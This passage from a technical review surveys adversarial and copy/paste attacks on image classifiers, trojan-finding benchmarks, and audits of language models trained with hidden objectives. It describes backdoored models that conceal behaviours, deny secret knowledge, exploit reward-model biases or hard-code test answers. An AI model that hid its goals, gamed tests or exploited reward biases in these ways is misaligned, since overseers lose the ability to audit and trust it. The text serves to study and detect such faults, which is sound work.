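To compare two classes, they arranged the cells by the difference between these estimates. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", a cell on the shark side also strongly supported "baseball". They concluded that one detector seemed to respond to both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark", and pasting in a larger one changed it to "baseball".

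Carter and colleagues tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 pictures of the source class. The network classified about two in five pictures as the target class, or about half when they used the best corner and size for the patch. They compared each object with a patch of random noise to check that the object wasn't just covering up the whale. These figures are success rates, unlike the averages over selected pictures in the 2021 work on generated patches. But they tested only one network, and they point out that optimised patches work much more reliably.

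Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described single neurons with logical formulas. Their network was a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes, such as corridors and swimming holes. They also had pictures in which people had labelled the pixels with objects, parts and colours. If $M$ is the set of pixels where a neuron is most active and $C$ is the set of pixels that fit a formula, the formula's score is

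$$\frac{|M\cap C|}{|M\cup C|}$$

The search starts with single labels and extends the best ones with AND, OR and NOT. Allowing up to ten labels raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099. That is a large relative gain, but the two sets of pixels still mostly don't overlap.

The formulas still predicted some mistakes. These neurons feed directly into the class scores, so the weight between a neuron and a class shows how much the neuron supports that class. One neuron that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Another neuron supports "swimming hole" and responds to water that isn't blue. Making the water blue changed the answer to "grotto".

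Mu and Andreas did the same with a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. One of its neurons responds to "nobody" in the second sentence and makes the answer "contradiction" more likely. When the first sentence describes three women preparing a meal in a kitchen, "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" may or may not be true, but the model labeled it a contradiction.

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, used ordinary phrases instead of formulas. They took the set $E$ of 15 images that activate a neuron most, with the active regions marked, and searched for the description $d$ with the highest value of

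$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d)$$

The first term rewards a description that a person would probably give of those regions. The second penalises a description that people would give of almost any neuron. The team suspected that neurons with very mixed descriptions cause mistakes, and one of these responded to animals and vehicles. When they pasted a military vehicle into a photograph that contained neither, an ImageNet classifier labelled the result "amphibian". This is weaker evidence than the baseball example, because it comes from a few chosen photographs and has no success rate.

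### Written labels

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, matches pictures with text. Many of its neurons respond both to a thing and to the word for it. One responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, guessed from this that they could fool the model with a pen and paper. In their best-known example, sticking a label that reads "iPod" on an apple makes CLIP classify the apple as an iPod.

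In a larger test, Goh and colleagues printed a word eight times at fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They found some of the words by looking for neurons that respond to particular text. For example, the neuron for piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. They found other words by trying out short class names. The table gives results for a linear classifier trained on CLIP's activations.

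| Text added | Target class | How they found it | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | Neuron | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | Class name | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | Neuron | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | Neuron | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The words found through neurons are more informative than the class names. "Meow" isn't the name of any class, so the model must associate the word with cats rather than match text in the picture to a class name.

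The iPod label is less clearly a mistake. The classifier has to choose from a fixed list of classes, and none of them is for an apple with a note on it, so its answer doesn't show that it represents the fruit as a music player. A dog covered in dollar signs that is classified as a piggy bank is a better example, since the picture contains neither a piggy bank nor the words "piggy bank".

CLIP is vulnerable to ordinary pixel attacks as well as handwritten labels. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort compared the two and found it very easy to change the model's answer with pixel changes that left the picture looking much the same, at least on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs.

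Knowing that the fault involves text does help with repairing it. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on ten classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the training pictures. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test pictures with random class names in the corner, compared with 69.9% on pictures without misleading text. The researchers used their descriptions of neurons to find 300 that respond to text, and deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. They had used the attacked pictures to decide how many neurons to delete, and the gain was 3.1 points when they didn't. *Dyslexify*, a later defence for CLIP itself, disables the attention heads (components that move information between parts of the picture) that carry written text. It improves performance on pictures with misleading text by up to 22%, without retraining.

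### SNAFUE: automating the search

All these attacks required a person to study the model and think of an object or a word. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated this step for images in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, using a method called SNAFUE ("Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings"). The method relies on the assumption that a photograph will affect the classifier's answer in much the same way as a synthetic patch if the two produce similar activations near the output.

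The user chooses a source class and a target class, such as "envelope" and "carton". SNAFUE makes 30 synthetic patches with a generator, much as in the 2021 work, and keeps the 10 that work best. It then runs these patches and 265,457 natural images through the classifier, each on its own, and records the activations in the penultimate layer, just before the class scores. If $v_i$ is the vector for synthetic patch $i$ and $u_j$ is the vector for natural image $j$, their cosine similarity is

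$$s_{ij}=\frac{u_j\cdot v_i}{\|u_j\|\,\|v_i\|}$$

Before this comparison, SNAFUE adjusts the synthetic patches' vectors to give less weight to neurons whose activation varies a lot from patch to patch. If a neuron has mean activation $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across the 10 patches, its weight is $1-\sigma/\mu$, or zero if $\sigma$ exceeds $\mu$. This favours neurons that all the patches activate to a similar degree. (The researchers also scale each patch's vector by how well the patch worked. Cosine similarity ignores length, so on paper this does nothing except drop the weakest patch, whose weight is zero.)

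SNAFUE takes the 300 natural images most similar to any of the synthetic patches, leaving out any image for which the target is among the classifier's ten most likely answers. This exclusion is a stricter form of the 2021 disguise check. SNAFUE then pastes each image at random places in 50 pictures of the source class and keeps the 10 natural images that raise the target's probability most.

Most of the saving in computation comes from the similarity step. Pasting every candidate into 50 pictures would take more than 13 million runs of the classifier for each attack, while screening 300 takes 15,000. The vectors for the natural images can also be reused for every later attack on the same classifier.

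### What SNAFUE found

Casper and colleagues first tried to reproduce the nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of. Three came from the activation atlases, three from the neuron descriptions of Hernandez's team, and three from the 2021 patches. SNAFUE found photographs that worked for all nine, and in most cases they showed objects similar to the originals. This is a good check on the search for objects, but it doesn't test the search for faults as a whole, because the researchers gave SNAFUE pairs of classes they already knew to be vulnerable.

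They then attacked a ResNet18 on a much larger scale. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they targeted the five classes that the network most confuses with it, for a total of 5,000 attacks with 10 natural patches each. In a separate experiment, they used 10 kinds of clothing as sources and 10 traffic-related classes, such as fire engines and street signs, as targets. They chose clothing because it often appears with people, and they were thinking of a vehicle that fails to recognise a pedestrian.

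In the table below, a patch works if it raises the share of source pictures classified as the target by at least 50 percentage points.

| Patches | Number tested | Number that worked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE, similar classes | 50,000 | 3,451 | 6.9% |
| SNAFUE, best patch for each similar pair | 5,000 | 963 | 19.3% |
| SNAFUE, clothing to traffic | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Control: crops of the target class, similar classes | not given | not given | 10.4% |

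These success rates come from the same 50 pictures used to choose the patches. With so few pictures, a rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so some patches that barely reached the threshold would probably miss it on new pictures. Casper and colleagues also report that in all but one of the 5,000 similar pairs, at least one natural patch fooled the network on at least one picture. This is easy to achieve, since each pair had ten patches and 50 pictures and the network already tended to confuse the two classes.

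The control is awkward for SNAFUE at first sight. The researchers cut patches from the centre of target-class photographs, screened them as strictly as SNAFUE's, and found that more of them worked. Someone who only wants to fool this network would do better to paste in a piece of the target. (In the 2021 tests, small photographs of the target had almost no effect. Here the classes were easier to confuse, the patches were larger, and the researchers kept only the best ones.)

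But SNAFUE couldn't use most such patches, because it excludes images that the network might classify as the target. We learn something about the network when a child's face makes it label a tandem bicycle a "tricycle", but we would learn very little if the patch were a piece of a tricycle. So the control weakens the claim that the objects SNAFUE finds are unusually powerful, but they are still mostly as useful for diagnosing the network.

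The filter can let through images that look very much like the target class. In an attack from "hippopotamus" to "Indian elephant", SNAFUE chose pictures of African elephants. Some of the 3,451 successes may also depend on such a resemblance.

A more useful control would screen 300 random photographs that pass the filter and keep the best 10. That would show how much of the success comes from the synthetic patches and how much from screening so many candidates. The screening may account for much of it. When Casper and colleagues varied the number of synthetic patches from 4 to 64, the natural patches worked about equally well, but screening more candidates did improve them. They suggest that the synthetic patches were redundant.

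The clothing experiment is the more serious setback. The synthetic patches usually fooled the network on more than half of the source pictures, but only one natural patch in a thousand did. If the synthetic patches worked mainly through features that a person can name, photographs with those features should have worked more often. Much of the synthetic patches' strength may come from patterns that photographs lack. Alternatively, the collection of photographs may have had no suitable objects, or the generator may have exaggerated a feature beyond anything in a real photograph. Casper and his co-authors leave open whether the problem lies in SNAFUE or in copy/paste attacks in general. Either way, for unrelated classes, the success of a generated patch is a poor predictor of whether ordinary objects will fool the network.

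### Faults in the data and faults in the representation

Casper and colleagues attribute some of the failures to biases in the training data. For example, pasting a cat into a picture of an envelope makes the network label it a carton, and pasting a young child into a picture of a bicycle built for two makes the network label it a tricycle. The training set may contain many cats sitting in cardboard boxes and many toddlers on tricycles. A network that learns these associations does well on test pictures from the same source, so an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the problem.

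They attribute other failures to how the network represents things. Black and white birds push its answer towards "killer whale", parallel lines towards "spatula", and red or orange cars towards "fiddler crab". The network probably uses some of the same neurons for cars and fiddler crabs, since photographs of the crabs presumably don't contain many cars. Carter's team suspected the same kind of overlap with the baseball and the shark's mouth.

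The difference affects how to fix the classifier. Adding pictures of cartons without cats might solve the envelope problem, but the crab problem has no such obvious gap in the data to fill. These explanations are mostly guesswork, however. The researchers chose the more plausible one by looking at the pasted objects, and they don't report counting the cats in the carton pictures.

Mu and Andreas used a better test: they tried the same change on other networks. Blue water also made several other networks trained on the same scenes label the swimming hole a grotto, so Mu and Andreas blamed the training data. The igloo change worked only on the original network, so they considered it a quirk of that model. This test isn't conclusive either, since networks trained in similar ways could develop similar representations for reasons largely unrelated to bias in the data. But it takes little work,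 and running it on SNAFUE's cats and crabs would have separated the two explanations much more firmly.

A person also has to identify what the chosen photographs have in common. A single photograph picked from a quarter of a million might fool the classifier through some accident of its pixels, but ten different photographs of cats are unlikely to all work that way. In other sets, the common feature is less clear. For an attack meant to make the classifier mistake one breed of brown dog for another, the photographs contained various combinations of brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass.

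Casper and colleagues tried to automate this step by captioning each photograph with one model and asking ChatGPT to summarise the captions. This worked for the cats and the children, but the summaries for the birds and cars left out the colours, and ChatGPT found no common theme for the parallel lines. The researchers attribute the classifier's mistakes to biased data in the two examples where the method worked, and to the representation in the three where it failed. The sample is tiny, but this split makes sense because captions usually name objects, and the faults in the representation involved colours and patterns.

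### Logos and other objects from the web

More recent searches have used vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, collected 87,000 logos, symbols and scraps of text from a dataset of captioned web images. They removed any text that exactly matched a class name, so their attacks differ from the written labels of 2021. They pasted each candidate at random places into about ten pictures per class and ranked the candidates by how often the model gave the target answer. They also searched for the best position for the top-ranked candidates.

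The method uses only the model's answers, not its gradients or activations. The objects it found are still fairly easy to interpret. Brown logos and animal symbols push the answer towards "brown hair", red and white designs towards "Japan", and medical symbols towards "senior". Misspellings such as "senors" also work. Success rates reached 90% for single items and nearly 100% for some combinations of text and graphics. Text worked best, and graphics without text worked worst.

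Qraitem and colleagues' evaluation is stricter than SNAFUE's in two ways. They measured success on pictures they had not used in the search. They also covered the same spot with a blank mask and counted only pictures the model still classified correctly, so a logo couldn't succeed just by hiding something important. But two of their five tasks, gender and smiling, are easy to attack because they have only two possible answers, so any mistake counts as a targeted success.

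They blame the models' training data, in which logos and captions often occur together. Models trained on a more carefully filtered dataset were only slightly more resistant. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the filter selected for image quality and matching captions and wasn't designed to remove logos. Describing the pasted item in the model's prompt reduced the success rate by up to 15%, and it helped least against graphics without text.

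*DASH* (2025) searches for whole photographs instead of objects to paste. It looks through a web-scale collection for images that make a vision-language model hallucinate an object that isn't in the picture, and uses an object detector to check whether the object is really absent. *DASH* counts a fault as systematic only if the collection contains enough similar misleading photographs. It therefore tests whether the failure recurs on new pictures of the same sort, which many copy/paste attacks don't do. However, the search can miss a real fault if the pictures that trigger it are rare on the web.

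## Whether such attacks help people find planted faults

Nobody has a list of an ordinary network's real faults against which to check an explanation such as the one about coloured circles, bees and flies. When researchers plant a trojan, they know its trigger, so they can check whether an explanation identifies it.

A trojan also resembles the faults that ordinary testing misses, because a test set reveals it only if some of the pictures happen to contain the trigger.

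### Twelve trojans in one network

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 by altering a small share of ImageNet's training pictures or labels and training the network for two more passes through the data. They chose the target classes at random, so common sense doesn't help anyone guess that a fork makes the network classify a picture as a cicada.

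| Type | How the researchers planted it | Triggers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pasted a small image onto 1 in 3,000 pictures and changed the label | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| Style | Redrew 1 in 3,000 pictures in the style of another image and changed the label | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82.0% to 100% |
| Natural object | Changed the label of pictures that already contained the object, about 1 in 1,500 | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 30.8% to 42.8% |

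The patches covered about 8% of the picture. Casper and colleagues pasted them at random places, varied their colours, and blurred their edges so that the network couldn't just learn to react to a sharp border. Half of the patch and style trojans are universal, and the others work on only one class. The green star, for example, makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan. To teach the network this restriction, the researchers also put the star on pictures of other things and left those labels correct.

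The natural-object trojans may be the most realistic. The researchers used an existing detector to find photographs containing forks and relabelled them as cicadas, without pasting anything into the pictures. Any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food in much the same way.

### What people could identify

The study compared nine methods. Three were feature-level attacks: the generator-made patches of 2021, a new version that fine-tunes the whole generator to produce many patches quickly, and SNAFUE. Two others optimised pixels directly: the patch method that Brown's team used for the toaster sticker, and TABOR, an older tool that reconstructs triggers and penalises large ones.

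The remaining four methods generated images that strongly activate a neuron. Two used the output neuron for the target class, and two used neurons in the layer before it. In each pair, one method built the image from waves (a Fourier method) and the other used a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position.

Casper and colleagues gave 1,000 people one of ten surveys each, so 100 people saw the results of each method and another 100 saw the results of all nine. For each trojan, a person looked at pictures from the method and chose the trigger from eight options. The wrong options resembled the right one in colour or meaning. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

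None of the nine methods helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The three feature-level attacks and the CPPN pictures of the output neuron did best on average. TABOR and the two Fourier methods did worst, with no convincing sign of success. People scored highest on the survey that combined all the methods, but the margin was not statistically significant.

The pixel patch ranked in the middle, behind all three feature-level attacks. Comparing it with the generator-made patches is the most direct way available to see how much people learn about a fault from each kind of attack, because both kinds of patch attacked the same network and the same target classes. The researchers also optimised both over random pictures, places and transformations, and penalised fine-grained patterns in both. The generator therefore seems to make the result more informative, at least for these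 12 faults in one network.

But the CPPN pictures of the output neuron are a kind of class impression, not patches, and in the 2021 experiments class impressions gave little hint of the traffic light that made the network classify bees as flies. Class impressions may have done better in this benchmark because of how the researchers planted the trojans. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training pictures, so relabelling 1 in 1,500 adds more than 800 fork pictures to a "cicada" class that has about 1,300 pictures of its own. This makes a fork a typical feature of the class, so a class impression should show it, whereas the traffic light was never typical of flies. The benchmark may therefore make class impressions look more useful for finding natural faults than they are.

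No method worked in general for the style triggers, which change the texture of the whole picture. The size of the patches doesn't seem to fully explain this, because the pictures of neurons fill the whole frame and they failed too. Some scores above 12.5% may be accidental. Casper and colleagues suspect that TABOR's output, which is essentially noise, sometimes happened to look more like the right option than the wrong ones.

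They give two explanations for why inner neurons were less helpful than the output neuron. A network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, so a picture of any one of them shows the trigger poorly. Many of the neurons they visualised also respond to things unrelated to the trigger. Their way of choosing neurons may have made this worse. They ran ordinary validation pictures through the network, doubled each neuron's activation in turn, and kept the ten neurons that raised the target class's score most. A neuron that responds mainly to forks would be close to zero on most of those pictures, so doubling its activation would barely change the score.

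SNAFUE is weak in a different way because it can only return photographs from its collection. In a separate check, the researchers added the four actual patch triggers to the collection. SNAFUE included the correct trigger among its ten chosen images for only two of them.

### Saliency maps

Saliency methods take a picture and produce a map of the pixels that mattered most to the network's answer, so they can't find a trigger that isn't in any of the user's pictures. Casper and colleagues made the task easier by giving 16 of these methods pictures with the patch trigger already in place. They measured how well each map matched the trigger's location, and compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

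Most of the methods did little or no better than the edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records how the network's output changes, beat it consistently on both networks tested. Five others were modestly better than the edge detector on average.

The experiment doesn't establish why, but one plausible reason is that ten of the 16 methods use gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes to the pixels. Once a trigger has made the network almost certain of "bullfrog", such changes hardly affect its output. Occlusion, by contrast, removes a whole piece of the trigger at once. The scoring may also have been harsh, because a map that marked only the eyes and mouth of the smiley emoji would help a person but would match the full square poorly.

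### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes its two tasks. In the first, teams had to beat the best earlier survey score of 49%. Yun's team set a new record with a modified version of the fine-tuned generator. In the second, teams had to name four secret natural-object triggers by any means, with no list of options.

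| Secret trigger | Target class | Success rate | Correct teams (of five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | 3 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 |

Two teams named all four triggers. One of them, Yun's, used a feature-level attack, so that kind of attack tied for the best result in the competition. An entry that used SNAFUE found only the spoon trigger.

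The other team to get all four did not attack the network. Its method, which *TextCAVs* (2024) describes, starts from a word such as "carrot" and uses CLIP to turn it into a direction $v$ in the classifier's activation space. It then computes

$$v\cdot\nabla_h\,\mathrm{logit}_c$$

which estimates how quickly the score for class $c$ rises as the activation $h$ moves in that direction. A person can try any word that comes to mind. To automate the search, the team computed the same number for an ordinary ImageNet network and looked for words with a large difference between the two.

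Yun's team also compared the trojaned network with a clean one. This helps a lot because it separates planted associations from natural ones. An engineer looking for natural faults has no clean copy to compare with.

A third entry, FEUD, complicates the case against pixel patches. It begins with an optimised patch much like the toaster sticker, uses CLIP to describe the patch in words, and uses a diffusion model to redraw it. FEUD identified three of the four triggers, and Casper and colleagues judged its pictures the most realistic. An optimised pixel patch can evidently hold enough information to identify a trigger, even if people have trouble seeing that information without help.

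Between them, the 2023 study and the competition produced methods that helped people find every patch and natural-object trojan. The style trojans remained unsolved.

### Audits of flawed language models

Researchers have run similar tests on language models, where the planted fault is usually a behaviour that the model doesn't reveal when asked. In the best-known auditing game, from 2025, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. Later versions replace the people with AI agents, which can repeat the game many times. The interpretability tools in these games mostly read sparse autoencoder latents or steer the model. The games therefore test whether a dictionary of features helps with diagnosis, but not whether inputs designed to switch a latent on or off would help.

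In the largest comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent investigates a model and submits ten guesses, and succeeds if any guess describes the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, agents succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools worked only with the model's text. They used a helper model to write many varied inputs and collected the outputs. The strongest raised the success rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model in the benchmark.

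Seeing a model's active latents did help agents in one case. One set of models criticised AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one of these models, agents that could only chat with it found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Agents that could also see the active latents found it in 8, because latents related to AI governance led them to ask about policy. Two of the text-only tools did better still, with 15 of 16.

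Agents can read the right latent and still miss the planted fault. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

Activation edits had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues computed one steering direction from the difference between honest and dishonest answers. Agents given this tool succeeded only 22.3% of the time, well below their rate with chat alone. The steered models often described faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating them. A different steering direction was one of the two best tools that used the model's internals, and it beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Both directions came from pairs of contrasting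 texts, not from a dictionary.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues found a similar ranking in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Another model had to guess the secret. Lists of active latents helped it beat simple baselines, but the best text-only methods did better in all three settings.

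*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports the least encouraging result for sparse autoencoders. The experiment used the hidden-objective model from the 2025 game. Its designers had first trained it on documents about a fictional study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. They had then trained it to exploit most of those biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. To win, an agent had to find the common cause of these odd habits, not just the habits themselves.

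Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably raise the success rate in any version of this test. They revealed individual habits, including a latent for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connects them. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, did better. It trains one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with this tool and no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

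The failure probably has to do with what the dictionary contains. In earlier work on the same model, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training documents, and failed with one trained without the documents about the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that sparse autoencoders may be a complicated way of searching for incriminating data here. If so, a dictionary has much the same limitation as SNAFUE's collection of photographs, since neither can be used to find something it doesn't include.

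### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Casper and colleagues concede that finding trojans may be much easier than debugging a real system, because planting a trojan tends to link the trigger strongly to the output. The patch triggers worked at least 92% of the time, and few of the photographs SNAFUE found for an ordinary network came close. The natural-object trojans are closer in strength to natural faults. The fork worked somewhat less often than the baseball that made a network mistake a whale for a shark, though the baseball only had to work on whales.

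However, stronger triggers don't seem to be easier to find. The style triggers were among the strongest, and nobody could reliably identify them. In the competition, more teams named the two weakest secret triggers than the two strongest. Four triggers are too few to establish a trend, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people find trojans only because the planted link is strong.

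A more serious difference is that the methods in the image study were given the target class, and the source class where there was one. Someone debugging a real classifier has to choose among a thousand classes and nearly a million pairs of classes before using any of these tools.

In one respect, planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. For the punching bag trojan, the entry that used SNAFUE guessed "boxing gloves". This counted as a failure because the right answer was a potted plant, but an ordinary ImageNet network could easily associate boxing gloves with punching bags, so the guess may have correctly described something else in the network. Another team, which drew pictures of the output neuron, also noticed that strong natural features tended to hide the planted ones. In a benchmark with only one right answer per class, finding natural associations earns no credit, even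 though auditors of a real network would be looking for them.

Training a language model on a narrow set of examples may change a small and easily interpreted part of it. Cywiński and colleagues thought this could make tools that read activations "unrealistically effective", so they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data when training two of their three kinds of model.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in different ways and found that the method greatly affected how easy the models were to audit. The easiest were models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, with an average success rate of 51.3% across tools. The average was 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training. On that harder group, 9 of the 12 tools did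 worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even the text-only tools, which did very well overall, lost nearly all of their advantage.

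## Attacks on named concepts and the rules that connect them

Researchers can get a known right answer by planting a trojan or by stating a rule the classifier should follow, such as labeling a red, octagonal sign a stop sign. An attacker can search for an image that makes the network break such a rule. But an ordinary classifier outputs only class scores, so someone first has to find out whether the network detects "red" and "octagonal".

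Researchers usually detect a concept, meaning a property for which people have collected labelled examples, by training a small classifier on the network's activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known version, the concept activation vector, which is a direction in activation space that separates, for example, striped pictures from others. When they perturbed pictures until a network labelled them "zebra", the concept scores had a different distribution from those of real zebras, which suggests that a pixel attack can produce a label without the concepts that normally go with it.

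Dankworth and Schwalbe proposed targeting such mismatches in attacks. In the October 2026 version of their paper, they and two co-authors test the idea on image classifiers and one language model.

### From a rule to a number

They freeze the network and attach a concept classifier to one of its hidden layers:

$$c(x)=\sigma\big(w_c\cdot h(x)+b_c\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for picture $x$, $w_c$ and $b_c$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. For traffic signs, these classifiers learned largely from 7,227 generated pictures that combine shapes, colours and symbols freely, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. On real roads only stop signs are octagonal, so a classifier trained on real pictures alone could confuse the shape with the word "STOP".

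Gradient-based attacks need a quantity that changes smoothly, and a rule in ordinary logic is just true or false. Fuzzy logic allows degrees of truth. In the product version, "$a$ and $b$" has the value $ab$ and "not $a$" has the value $1-a$. "If $\alpha$ then $\beta$" means "not $\alpha$, or $\beta$", so its value is

$$1-\alpha(1-\beta)$$

For the stop sign rule, $\alpha$ is the score for "red" times the score for "octagonal", and $\beta$ is the network's score for "stop sign". The Gödel version replaces the product with the smaller of the two values and uses the larger for "or". The table shows three made-up cases.

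| Picture | Red | Octagonal | Stop sign | Truth of rule (product) | Truth of rule (Gödel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| After attack A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.1 |
| After attack B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.9 |

Both attacks make the network miss the stop sign, but only attack A breaks the rule. After attack B, the network also fails to detect an octagon, so its answer is consistent with the concepts it detects.

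The search can use any standard method. Dankworth and Schwalbe mainly use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and brings the picture back within the budget after each one. They minimise the rule's truth value instead of the score for the correct class. In the first row of the table, lowering the stop sign score reduces the product value about 16 times as fast as raising the octagon score by the same amount. An attack on a correctly classified picture therefore starts much like an ordinary one, and the concepts begin to matter once the stop sign score has fallen.

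### Ordinary attacks as special cases

If $\alpha$ is always true, the value of the rule is $\beta$. Breaking "true implies stop sign" means making the network answer anything except "stop sign", which is an ordinary untargeted attack. Breaking "true implies not ambulance" means making it answer "ambulance", which is a targeted attack.

A real condition on the left makes success harder. To break $\alpha\Rightarrow l$, the network has to detect $\alpha$ and also fail to answer $l$, whereas an untargeted attack requires only the failure. Every output that breaks the rule would thus also count as a success for the ordinary attack:

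$$\mathcal{Y}^-_{\alpha\Rightarrow l}\subseteq\mathcal{Y}^-_{l}$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^-$ is the set of class outputs that count as a success. The same argument works for targeted attacks.

This proof covers a single rule that concludes with a single class. The experiments use lists of rules, and breaking any one of them is enough, so the set of successful attacks can be larger than for an ordinary attack on one class. Some rules also count pictures that the network classifies correctly, which an ordinary attack would not. For example, an attack on "not octagonal implies not stop sign" succeeds if the network still classifies the picture as a stop sign but the concept classifier no longer detects an octagon. In the experiments, rule attacks did change the class less often than ordinary attacks. On a small network for handwritten digits, they changed it for 40% of pictures, compared with 90%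 for ordinary PGD.

### Retraining on broken rules

Dankworth and Schwalbe retrained five kinds of network on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, with five runs of each. The networks ranged from LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, to VGG-16 and a vision transformer. They used handwritten digits, German traffic signs, and a biased version of the traffic signs in which the colour of a small rectangle at the left edge of every picture indicated the class. A network could therefore score well in training on the biased version without using the sign itself.

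The researchers scored the networks by F1, which combines the share of a network's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The maximum score is 1. As a control, they also retrained networks on pictures that made the rules *more* true. The table gives F1 scores for networks that were first trained on the biased signs. The test pictures presumably lacked the helpful rectangle, since some networks scored very badly before retraining.

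| Network | No retraining | Ordinary PGD | Rule-breaking | Rule-strengthening (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

The rule-breaking attacks beat ordinary PGD by 0 to 0.020. Dankworth and Schwalbe call the improvement significant for the larger networks, but the largest gain, for ResNet-8, is less than half the standard deviation between runs. Based on the reported means and deviations, only the vision transformer's gain exceeds two standard errors, and ordinary retraining alone achieves about 98% of that network's improvement.

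Even the control removed nearly all of the bias. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly ten times the 8/255 limit in the photograph protocol described earlier. Noise that strong can obscure a small coloured rectangle, which may explain why all three kinds of retraining worked.

Ordinary retraining gave better protection against PGD. On attacked traffic signs, the vision transformer scored 0.866 after ordinary retraining and 0.689 after rule-based retraining. The gap was smaller for the other networks, but none did better with rule-based retraining. This test favours ordinary retraining, which used the same kind of attack. However, rule-based retraining had no clear advantage on its own attack either. On pictures made to break the rules, networks retrained in either way usually satisfied about the same share of the rules, and the vision transformer did worse after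 rule-based retraining, satisfying 56% compared with 65% after ordinary retraining.

The language model experiment used a small Qwen model that classifies C functions as vulnerable or safe. The rule was, roughly, that an unsafe memory operation without the proper checks implies a vulnerability. The researchers rewrote functions without changing their behavior, for example by renaming variables. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on rewrites that changed its answer and another on rewrites that changed whether the rule held. F1 fell from 0.569 to 0.423 for the first copy and rose to 0.587 for the second, whose accuracy barely changed (64.9% to 65.0%). The second set of rewrites therefore avoided the damage that the first caused, but didn't make the model noticeably better at the task.

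These gains are too small to show better diagnosis, and F1 is the wrong measure of it. None of the experiments used a broken rule to describe a fault or predict a new failure. The only repair tested, removing a shortcut, worked almost as well without the rules.

### The network, the concept classifier or the rule

A broken rule may mean that the network made an error, that the concept classifier misread the network, or that the rule is wrong.

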